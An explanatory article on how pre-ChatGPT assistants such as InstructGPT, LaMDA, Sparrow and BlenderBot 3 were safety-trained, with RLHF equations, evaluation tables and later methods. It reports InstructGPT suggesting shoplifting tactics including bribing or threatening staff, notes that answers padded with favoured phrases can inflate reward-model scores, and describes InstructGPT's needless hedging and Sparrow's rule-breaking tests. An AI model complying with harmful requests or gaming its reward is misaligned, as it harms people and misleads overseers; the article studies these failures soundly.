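# Safety-trained language models before ChatGPT: what InstructGPT, WebGPT, LaMDA, Sparrow, BlenderBot 3 and Anthropic's first assistants showed

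## How a language model is made into an assistant, and which ones existed before ChatGPT

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in a passage from a very large amount of text. Before it has had any other training, researchers call it a *base model*. To turn a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers add further training (*post-training*), screening software, or both, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of this work concerns safety, because a program that predicts internet text will also reproduce the internet's abuse and errors.

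Between January 2021 and November 2022, five organisations built assistants of this kind: OpenAI, the San Francisco company that made the base model GPT-3; Google; DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Some of the systems were released to paying customers or on a public website. Others were used only by staff and paid raters. ChatGPT came last, on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that many of the lessons behind ChatGPT's safeguards came from deploying earlier models.

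### Why a base model continues text

Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of the InstructGPT models, that this objective differs from safely doing what a user wants.

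To show the difference, OpenAI gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the same prompt (the text a user types in): "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of answering, GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same sort, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

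GPT-3's output is useless as an answer but rather good as a prediction. A line like the prompt could easily appear on a webpage in a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as though the prompt were text on a random webpage.

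Falsehoods have a similar origin. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA*, Google's paper on its dialogue model of that name, how a large model continues a news article when given the opening. It writes confident statements in a brisk journalistic style, because news articles continue that way, but none of the statements has a reliable source. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, that a bigger model is not automatically better at following a user's intent.

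GPT-3 presumably had enough information about the moon landing to explain it. OpenAI described its post-training as "unlocking" abilities that the base model already had but that users struggled to bring out with clever prompts. The company reasoned that post-training used too little computing power and data, less than 2% of the amounts used in the original training, to teach the model much that was new.

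### Prompts, training and filters

The easiest way to get an assistant out of a base model is *prompting*, which means placing text before the user's message to make a helpful answer the likeliest continuation. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), Anthropic's first paper on its assistant, used a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, which two team members wrote without trying hard to optimize performance. At OpenAI, two researchers competed for an hour each to find the best opening for GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues used the winner as a baseline. Askell and colleagues point out a weakness of prompting, which is that the model imitates a character that seems honest and may imply that it can book a flight when it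 can't.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) changes the model's weights. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers much as it earlier trained on webpages, until it tends to produce similar answers. Some tasks need this step. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looks things up in a text-only browser, had to issue commands in a format it had not learned from webpages, so Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) collected around 6,000 examples of people using the browser. The researchers doubted that imitation alone would take a model far beyond the people it copies.

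In a *preference comparison*, a person reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one or ranks them all. The people who do this, and who also write the example answers, are called labelers. The teams behind Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 had people rate replies one at a time instead of comparing them, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's paper on its Sparrow assistant.

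People can't rank every answer a model writes, so developers train a second model on the human judgements they have. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher when labelers would probably like the answer better. Its scores depend on who the labelers were and what instructions they followed. For InstructGPT, the labelers were about 40 contractors, and OpenAI's researchers wrote their guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

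*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts without anyone having to write or judge anything. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, so an assistant can learn to score well with answers that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues therefore both added a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Writers often use the term RLHF for any training that involves human ratings, but strictly it covers only training that changes the weights to raise a reward model's score. The looser usage has misled people. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects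 its author's earlier claims, made over several months, that RLHF had caused a model's odd behaviour, when the model had never been trained with RLHF.

A reward model can also be useful without further training of the language model. In *reranking*, the language model generates several answers to a question, the reward model (or another scoring model) rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. WebGPT generated as many as 64. Nakano and colleagues call this "rejection sampling" or "best-of-n". It requires extra computing for every question, whereas RLHF requires it only once, during training.

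A *safety classifier* estimates whether a message breaks a safety standard, and the surrounding software blocks or discards messages that look too risky. LaMDA's software discarded candidate replies that fell below a safety threshold before ranking the rest for quality, so a reply rated unsafe was rejected however good it was otherwise. OpenAI put a filter around ChatGPT that warned about or blocked some kinds of content, and expected that for a while it would miss some bad messages and block some innocent ones.

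Most of the systems combined several of these tools. Fine-tuning and RLHF change the model's weights, so their effects are present in every copy of the model, while a prompt, a reranker or a separate filter protects people only as long as whoever runs the model keeps it switched on.

### What "safety" meant

In these projects, "safety" covered three separate aims: keeping toxic or biased text out of the output, avoiding false statements, and declining harmful requests. A model can meet some of these aims and still fail others. For example, it might give polite, accurate instructions for making a bomb, or it might refuse but justify the refusal with an invented law.

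Toxicity seems the simplest of these to measure, and researchers had ready-made tests for it, such as RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that a model has to continue. To test for bias, they gave a model pairs of sentences that can expose a stereotype and checked which one it rated as more likely. Whether a toxic sentence does harm depends on where it is used. A slur is harmful in a customer chat but may be useful for training a program that detects slurs. Ouyang and colleagues at first had labelers mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how the text would be used. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant or whether it denigrated a protected group.

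The laboratories used different terms for whether an assistant tells the truth. Askell and colleagues wanted assistants to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the phrase caught on. But honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what it says, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to read a model's beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead: whether the model's statements about the world were true, and whether it made up details in tasks such as summarising a text. Glaese and colleagues also changed "honest" to "correct", explaining that their methods did not address honesty directly. Google chose a narrower measure, *groundedness*. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the share whose claims a known source supports. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee accuracy, since the source may be wrong, but it does let a reader check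 the claims.

InstructGPT was not trained to decline harmful requests. Its labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced the training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that they let the model comply with harmful requests. In January 2022, OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem. OpenAI's evidence for calling InstructGPT safer than GPT-3 therefore concerned toxicity and truthfulness, not refusals.

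Anthropic did train its assistants to refuse harmful requests, but it treated refusal as only one part of "harmlessness". Askell and colleagues described a harmless assistant as one that avoids offensive or discriminatory language and also politely refuses to help build a bomb. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers (people paid by the task, usually online) try to draw out either toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and pooled the results as harmlessness data. A single harmlessness score from such data cannot show how much of an improvement comes from less offensive language and how much from refusing harmful requests.

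### Who could use the systems, and what their use can show

A system is *tested only* if no one but staff and paid raters ever sees it, in *limited release* if it is open to a selected or restricted group, and *deployed* if it is open to customers or the public. The evidence from each kind of system has different gaps.

Testing with paid raters gives the cleanest numbers, because researchers can give two models the same prompts and count the results. For Sparrow, DeepMind showed each participant one rule, asked them to talk the model into breaking it, and then had them judge whether it had. The *violation rate* is the share of these conversations in which the model broke the rule. It doesn't measure how the model behaves with people who aren't following a researcher's instructions. In *BlenderBot 3*, Meta's report on its public chatbot, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that the instructions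 given to crowdworkers largely determine what their conversations contain, and that these instructions are unlikely to match the changing wishes of ordinary users. Even with prompts from real customers, InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what the customer had wanted, and they couldn't see where the answer would appear.

In a limited release, people use a model for their own purposes, but they have been selected. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards OpenAI's networks. The customer prompts they used came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, rather than from finished products. If a limited release goes smoothly, that may be only because nobody who wanted to cause trouble was given access.

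Public deployment exposes a model to adversarial users. Shuster and colleagues cite Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as an example of what such users can do to a public system. Deployment is the best way to find failures that no researcher thought to test, but it is a poor way to measure how often failures happen, because many bad replies go unreported and there is usually no comparable group of users on a model without the safety training. Safeguards other than training also affect the results. Alongside InstructGPT, OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they went live, supplied content filters and monitored for misuse. If little went wrong, that is evidence that the whole arrangement worked, and it is hard to say how much was due to the training.

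### The systems from January 2021 to November 2022

OpenAI released its first instruction-following model to API users in January 2021. The model was trained only to imitate demonstrations, and OpenAI later used prompts people had tried on it in the Playground to train its successors. A year after that release, the InstructGPT models became the API's default, but the versions customers received had not been trained with the RLHF described in the research paper.

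Access to models from outside OpenAI was mostly narrower. The exception was Meta, which opened a public website to adults in the United States and let people download the weights. When ChatGPT appeared, Google was rolling LaMDA out in a test environment and DeepMind had decided against releasing Sparrow for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

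OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to API customers on 28 November 2022 and ChatGPT on 30 November. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human ratings, describes text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, unlike its predecessor, text-davinci-002. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) placed text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in the GPT-3.5 series.

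In the table, size is the number of parameters, or weights, in billions (B) or millions (M). Dates are publication dates for research systems and release dates for products.

| System | Developer | Date | Size | Post-training method | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction model | OpenAI | January 2021 | Not announced | SFT on demonstrations | Limited release: API users, mostly from a waitlist | Ouyang and colleagues |
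| First Anthropic assistant | Anthropic | December 2021 | Up to 52B | Prompting, plus training to behave as if the prompt were present | Tested only | Askell and colleagues |
| WebGPT | OpenAI | December 2021 | 760M, 13B, 175B | SFT, then reranking with a reward model | Tested only | Nakano and colleagues |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | Up to 137B | SFT, safety classifier, reranking for quality | Tested only at publication; limited release by November 2022 | Thoppilan and colleagues; The Decoder |
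| InstructGPT, API default | OpenAI | 27 January 2022 | Not announced (research versions 1.3B, 6B, 175B) | SFT on human-written and top-rated model answers (OpenAI's name: FeedME) | Deployed: API customers | OpenAI; *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* |
| Second Anthropic assistant | Anthropic | April 2022 | Up to 52B | RLHF on separate helpfulness and harmlessness data | Tested only | Bai and colleagues |
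| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | 3B, 30B, 175B | SFT on dialogue and safety tasks | Deployed: US adults, public website | Shuster and colleagues |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70B | Prompting, RLHF with written rules, reranking | Tested only | Glaese and colleagues |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 28 November 2022 | Not announced | RLHF | Deployed: API customers | Scale |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | Not announced | SFT on dialogues, then RLHF; separate content filter | Deployed: free public preview | OpenAI |

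Four of the ten systems used RLHF in the strict sense. Only staff and paid raters used Anthropic's and DeepMind's, and the two that customers or the public could use were released two days apart.

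## Learning from ranked answers: what the InstructGPT experiments found

The InstructGPT paper is OpenAI's fullest account of RLHF from before ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues put GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters through three training steps and compared the results with the original GPT-3. Their findings apply to those research models, while OpenAI's customers received models made with a different method, FeedME.

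### Three steps and their data

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 trained on good answers that labelers wrote to about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, labelers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on the rankings. The third step, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The fine-tuned model generated about 256,000 answers during this step, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them.

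| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write one answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Labelers had to write most of the demonstration prompts themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom sent it instructions. The 11,295 figure overstates the variety of these prompts, because labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then built several training prompts from it.

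Of the customers' prompts in the ranking data, 46% asked for a piece of text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% asked an open question and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. They put each customer's prompts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that no model could do well on the test by having trained on the same customer's prompts.

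### From a ranking to a score

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A labeler who ranks four answers produces six comparisons, one for each pair, and a labeler who ranks nine produces 36.

To build the reward model, the researchers took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to make this loss as small as possible:

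$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the answer the labeler preferred in a pair, and *y_l* is the other answer. The reward model, whose weights are θ, gives them the scores *r(x, y_w)* and *r(x, y_l)*. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the model's predicted probability that the labeler preferred *y_w*. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. Training lowers this loss across all the rankings.

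If the reward model scores the labeler's preferred answer 1 point above the other, it assigns that choice a probability of σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training.

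For a whole ranking, a labeler might order four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model might score them 2, 1, 0 and −1. Three of the six pairs then have a score gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3, so the average loss is 0.21. If the reward model swaps the scores of B and C, it puts that pair in the wrong order and the average loss rises to 0.37.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The researchers therefore shifted the scale until the labelers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. They also found that pairs from the same ranking were too similar to treat as independent examples. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (memorised its training examples instead of learning a general pattern) in a single pass through the data. They solved this by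 feeding in all the pairs from a prompt together, which also reduced the computation needed.

The finished reward model predicted the choices of the labelers who trained it about 72% of the time. Those labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. On roughly a quarter of pairs, the labelers had no shared preference for the model to learn.

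### What the model gains and loses points for

The third step used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes a model's weights in small, limited moves towards answers that earn more reward. The model tries to maximise this quantity:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\Big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\Big]$$

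*E* stands for an average over many examples. The first term, *r(x, y)*, is the reward model's score for the answer. In the second term, π^RL is the probability the model in training assigns to the answer, and π^SFT is the probability the supervised model from the first step assigns to it. If the model in training is much more likely to write the answer than the supervised model, the logarithm of the ratio is large and this term lowers the answer's total score. Researchers call this the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the penalty's strength, and OpenAI used 0.02.

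The penalty can reverse the reward model's ranking of two answers. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) scores 2.0, perhaps because it is padded with phrases the reward model scores highly, and the new model is 1.65 times as likely as the supervised model to write each token. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, which adds up to 50 over 100 tokens. Multiplying 50 by the penalty coefficient of 0.02 gives a penalty of 1.0, which halves the score to 1.0. A plainer answer of the same length scores only 1.5, but the new model is just 1.05 times as likely to write each token, so the penalty is about 0.1 and the plainer answer ends up with the higher score, 1.4.

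OpenAI's researchers tried several strengths for the penalty. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to those trained with a hundred times the usual penalty, which could barely move away from the supervised model. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The last term, which doesn't involve the labelers, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 originally learned from. OpenAI set its weight, γ, at 27.8. The researchers added this *pretraining mix* because models trained without it got worse at several standard language tests. Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the version with the mix.

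### Which answers people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues compared the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers judged each model's answer against one from the 175-billion-parameter supervised model and rated every answer from 1 to 7.

Labelers ranked GPT-3's answers lowest. A well-chosen opening prompt improved them a good deal, supervised fine-tuning improved them further, and reinforcement learning produced the best answers. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. They preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the opening prompt, which is probably the fairer comparison, since few serious users would have used GPT-3 without one. Labelers even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

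This test could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the prompts for earlier instruction-following models, in a style that GPT-3 handles badly. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

The type of data also mattered. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using around a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers blamed the mismatch between academic tasks and what people wanted. Question answering and classification made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

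This training took little computing power. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. The largest supervised model took 4.9 and the largest InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% of GPT-3's total. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a bigger model. That conclusion is about how much people like the answers, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did not become as knowledgeable as a model a hundred times its size.

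### Fewer invented facts

One of the clearest results on truthfulness comes from *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Labelers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is a big improvement, but about one in five InstructGPT answers still contained something invented, even though the correct information was in the prompt.

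The evidence from TruthfulQA is less clear. This test has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Grading software rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both truthful and informative, compared with 69% of the largest InstructGPT's. Two of the test's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, then pointed out that the automatic grading exaggerated the gains. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvements under human grading as "small but significant", although their introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the smallest GPT-3.

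InstructGPT's behaviour also depended on its instructions. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to say something false.

### Toxicity depended on the instruction

The safety results are weaker than the preference results. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction.

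In the experiment, each model had to complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers tried three versions: the opening by itself, the opening with a request for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion, and the opening with a request for the most biased and offensive language possible. Perspective API, a program that rates the toxicity of text, scored the results. These are the average scores for the largest models, where higher means more toxic:

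| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

On these averages, the improvement from the respectful instruction is about 16%, smaller than the 25% drop in the number of toxic outputs. The deterioration in the bottom row is larger, at 40%. At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT's score was almost double GPT-3's (0.512 against 0.261). The absolute numbers in every column are higher than in other research using this test because OpenAI deliberately chose many toxic openings.

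InstructGPT's training taught it to follow instructions, so it was better than GPT-3 at producing both polite and toxic text on request. The supervised model, which had learned only from demonstrations, was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three rows. Human raters also found it the least toxic model, but they liked its completions least and thought them the least plausible continuations. The researchers suspected that many were very short or broken. Like the software's scores, the human ratings, which covered 1,729 prompts, showed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without any instruction.

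InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of bias. Both tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the two sentences, using *entropy*, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one sentence gets all the probability. On Winogender, a set of 120 pairs about gender and occupations, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737, close to the score of a model that favoured one sentence by about 80 to 20 in every pair. On CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,508 pairs covering more kinds of stereotype, the scores were 0.410 and 0.413.

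Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made these scores worse, with Winogender falling to 0.696 and CrowS-Pairs to 0.243. The researchers attribute this to the instruction making the model more certain of its choice, whether or not that choice fits a stereotype. If they are right, the scores partly reflect the model's confidence, which makes it hard to tell how biased it was.

OpenAI also had labelers check answers to ordinary customer prompts for sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups and encouragement of abuse. InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 here, and OpenAI explained in a footnote to its announcement that such content was equally rare from both models. This suggests that everyday customers seldom saw such content, but it is little evidence about what happens when people try to elicit it.

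### Why InstructGPT helped with harmful requests

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with similar questions, including how to get away with murder, and avoided giving harmful advice only because it never answered. InstructGPT did answer, and suggested choosing a quiet part of the store, switching bar codes, and bribing or threatening an employee.

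InstructGPT's answer was consistent with its training, in which labelers put helpfulness first. They put truth and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, so the reward model was not trained on that standard. Even in those evaluations, they could rank a much more helpful answer higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not something like medical advice or a loan application.

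The training data also contained little from which the models could have learned caution. Labelers marked about 7% of the ranking prompts as sensitive, and only 0.4% included an explicit safety requirement. Fewer than 1% of the demonstration prompts were sensitive.

OpenAI postponed training its models to refuse requests partly because acceptable risk differs between applications, and the researchers thought customers might need to be able to adjust what a model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. They expected the same ranking method could teach refusals, and planned to try it. Anthropic published results from training on harmlessness judgements a few months later.

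The grocery-store answer doesn't prove that RLHF cannot make a model refuse, because Ouyang and colleagues did not try to train InstructGPT to do so. Its popularity with labelers also isn't evidence that its safety training worked against misuse. Ouyang and colleagues call its tendency to follow harmful instructions "perhaps the greatest limitation" of their models.

### The alignment tax

When training for safety or helpfulness makes a model worse at something else, researchers call the loss an *alignment tax*. If the safer model is noticeably less capable, developers have a reason to use the less safe one.

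Reinforcement learning without the pretraining mix substantially lowered benchmark scores. The table gives scores for the largest models with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, with DROP also requiring some arithmetic, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a scene.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RL without the mix | InstructGPT (with the mix) |
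|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mix recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and InstructGPT outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning had already caused most of the loss before reinforcement learning began.

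InstructGPT comes closer to GPT-3 when the prompt includes a few worked examples, matching it on SQuADv2 at about 70 and trailing by two points on DROP, at 33.3 against 35.3. These tests compare a model's wording with a short reference answer, and the examples show the model what form to use, so some of the apparent loss may come from the form of its answers.

Strengthening the KL penalty, the simpler remedy because it keeps the model close to its starting point, didn't work. In experiments on the smallest model, even a penalty a hundred times the normal strength didn't restore the reading-comprehension scores, and it made the reward-model scores much worse.

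However, the mix doubled the training time. The researchers also warned that rewarding a model for predicting internet text might bring back some of the bad behavior found in that text, and their TruthfulQA results give some reason for concern. According to the automatic grading, the smallest model was truthful and informative on 52% of questions after reinforcement learning without the mix, and on 29% with it. The grading exaggerated gains, so the true difference may be smaller, but the lower score with the mix fits the human graders' finding that the smallest InstructGPT was no more truthful than GPT-3.

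### Whose preferences the model learned

InstructGPT's reward model learned the choices of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale.

Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. They were mostly English speakers. Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, to save money, so the data rarely shows where labelers would have disagreed.

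OpenAI had also selected the labelers partly for agreeing with its own staff. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They looked for about 75% agreement but did not apply the cutoff strictly. They wanted people who would notice content that might offend different groups, but selecting for agreement also meant that the labelers' judgements were not independent of OpenAI's.

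Customers had influence too, because their prompts determined which tasks the model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer's interests can conflict with those of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, and its users may not.

To test whether the model had learned only the tastes of its 40 labelers, the researchers hired others who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and this fell only to 69.6% for the held-out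 group. Both results are good evidence against overfitting to particular labelers, but much weaker evidence about the wider public, since the new labelers came from the same two suppliers and the five groups had all passed the same test.

The labelers' instructions could shape the model in ways nobody intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that this hedging came from their guidelines, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. On this explanation, labelers gave higher marks to cautious answers, the reward model learned the pattern, and reinforcement learning then made InstructGPT hedge even on questions with an obvious answer. The explanation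 is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the instructions and training again.

Despite its caution, InstructGPT could also accept a nonsensical premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an outside test of nine models. It compared the spread of each model's answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the spread of answers from each of 60 demographic groups. Models that had learned from human feedback matched the general public less well than base models did, and their answers shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

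OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for how well it matched both conservatives and liberals. The later text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, and its score fell further for conservatives, to 0.68, than for liberals, to 0.72. Santurkar and colleagues explain that this model tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, so it failed to reproduce the disagreement within any group. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers on religion, however, were fairly conservative.

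The study can't establish that the labelers caused the shift, even though many of OpenAI's had degrees. text-davinci-003 belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series, so human feedback was not the only thing that had changed, and the researchers' guidelines and the customers' prompts may have mattered as much as the labelers' opinions. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that the method could fit a model to *some* group's preferences, and had not claimed that their labelers were the right people to ask. They suggested that developers might one day train models that different groups could adjust to their own preferences.

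### How the recipe had changed by 2026

The three steps remained the standard recipe for a while. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace later changes through the published methods of leading models. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 repeated the cycle of ranking and reinforcement learning several times and scored helpfulness and safety with separate reward models. A year later, Llama 3 dropped reinforcement learning and used its reward model only to select the best of several answers for further training.

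Llama 3's training also used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, so that step needs no reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune than RLHF and a standard alternative for open-weight models.

A bigger change was in the source of the reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether computer code passes its tests, without using human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method central to its R1 model in January 2025. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RLVR has become the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents, while RLHF and DPO are used to make assistants follow instructions and respect safety limits.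 RLHF, the final step of InstructGPT's training, became one part of a longer process aimed mainly at improving ability.

By 2026, many developers no longer trained one model from start to finish. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a method that starts with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, then makes several copies of the model and uses reinforcement learning to turn each into a specialist in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally, a single student model writes its own answers and trains to bring its probabilities for every token closer to those the specialist in that subject would have given.

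The student minimises the same kind of divergence that appears in InstructGPT's KL penalty. That penalty kept the model close to its earlier version while it was trained to increase a reward, but here the divergence is the whole objective, and minimising it moves the student towards a teacher. In a test across three fields, Ma and colleagues found that the student acquired about 94% of the specialists' gains, compared with 88% for a model trained on all the fields together. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted the approach, though Lambert and Timbers note that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines its specialists in another way.

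Developers also rely less on human rankings now for tasks that no program can check. For DeepSeek-V4, they gave up the conventional reward model, which turns large numbers of human judgements into a single score. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model itself judges answers against *rubrics*, written lists of what a good answer should contain, and the developers use reinforcement learning to improve its judging as well. They still use a small set of human annotations.

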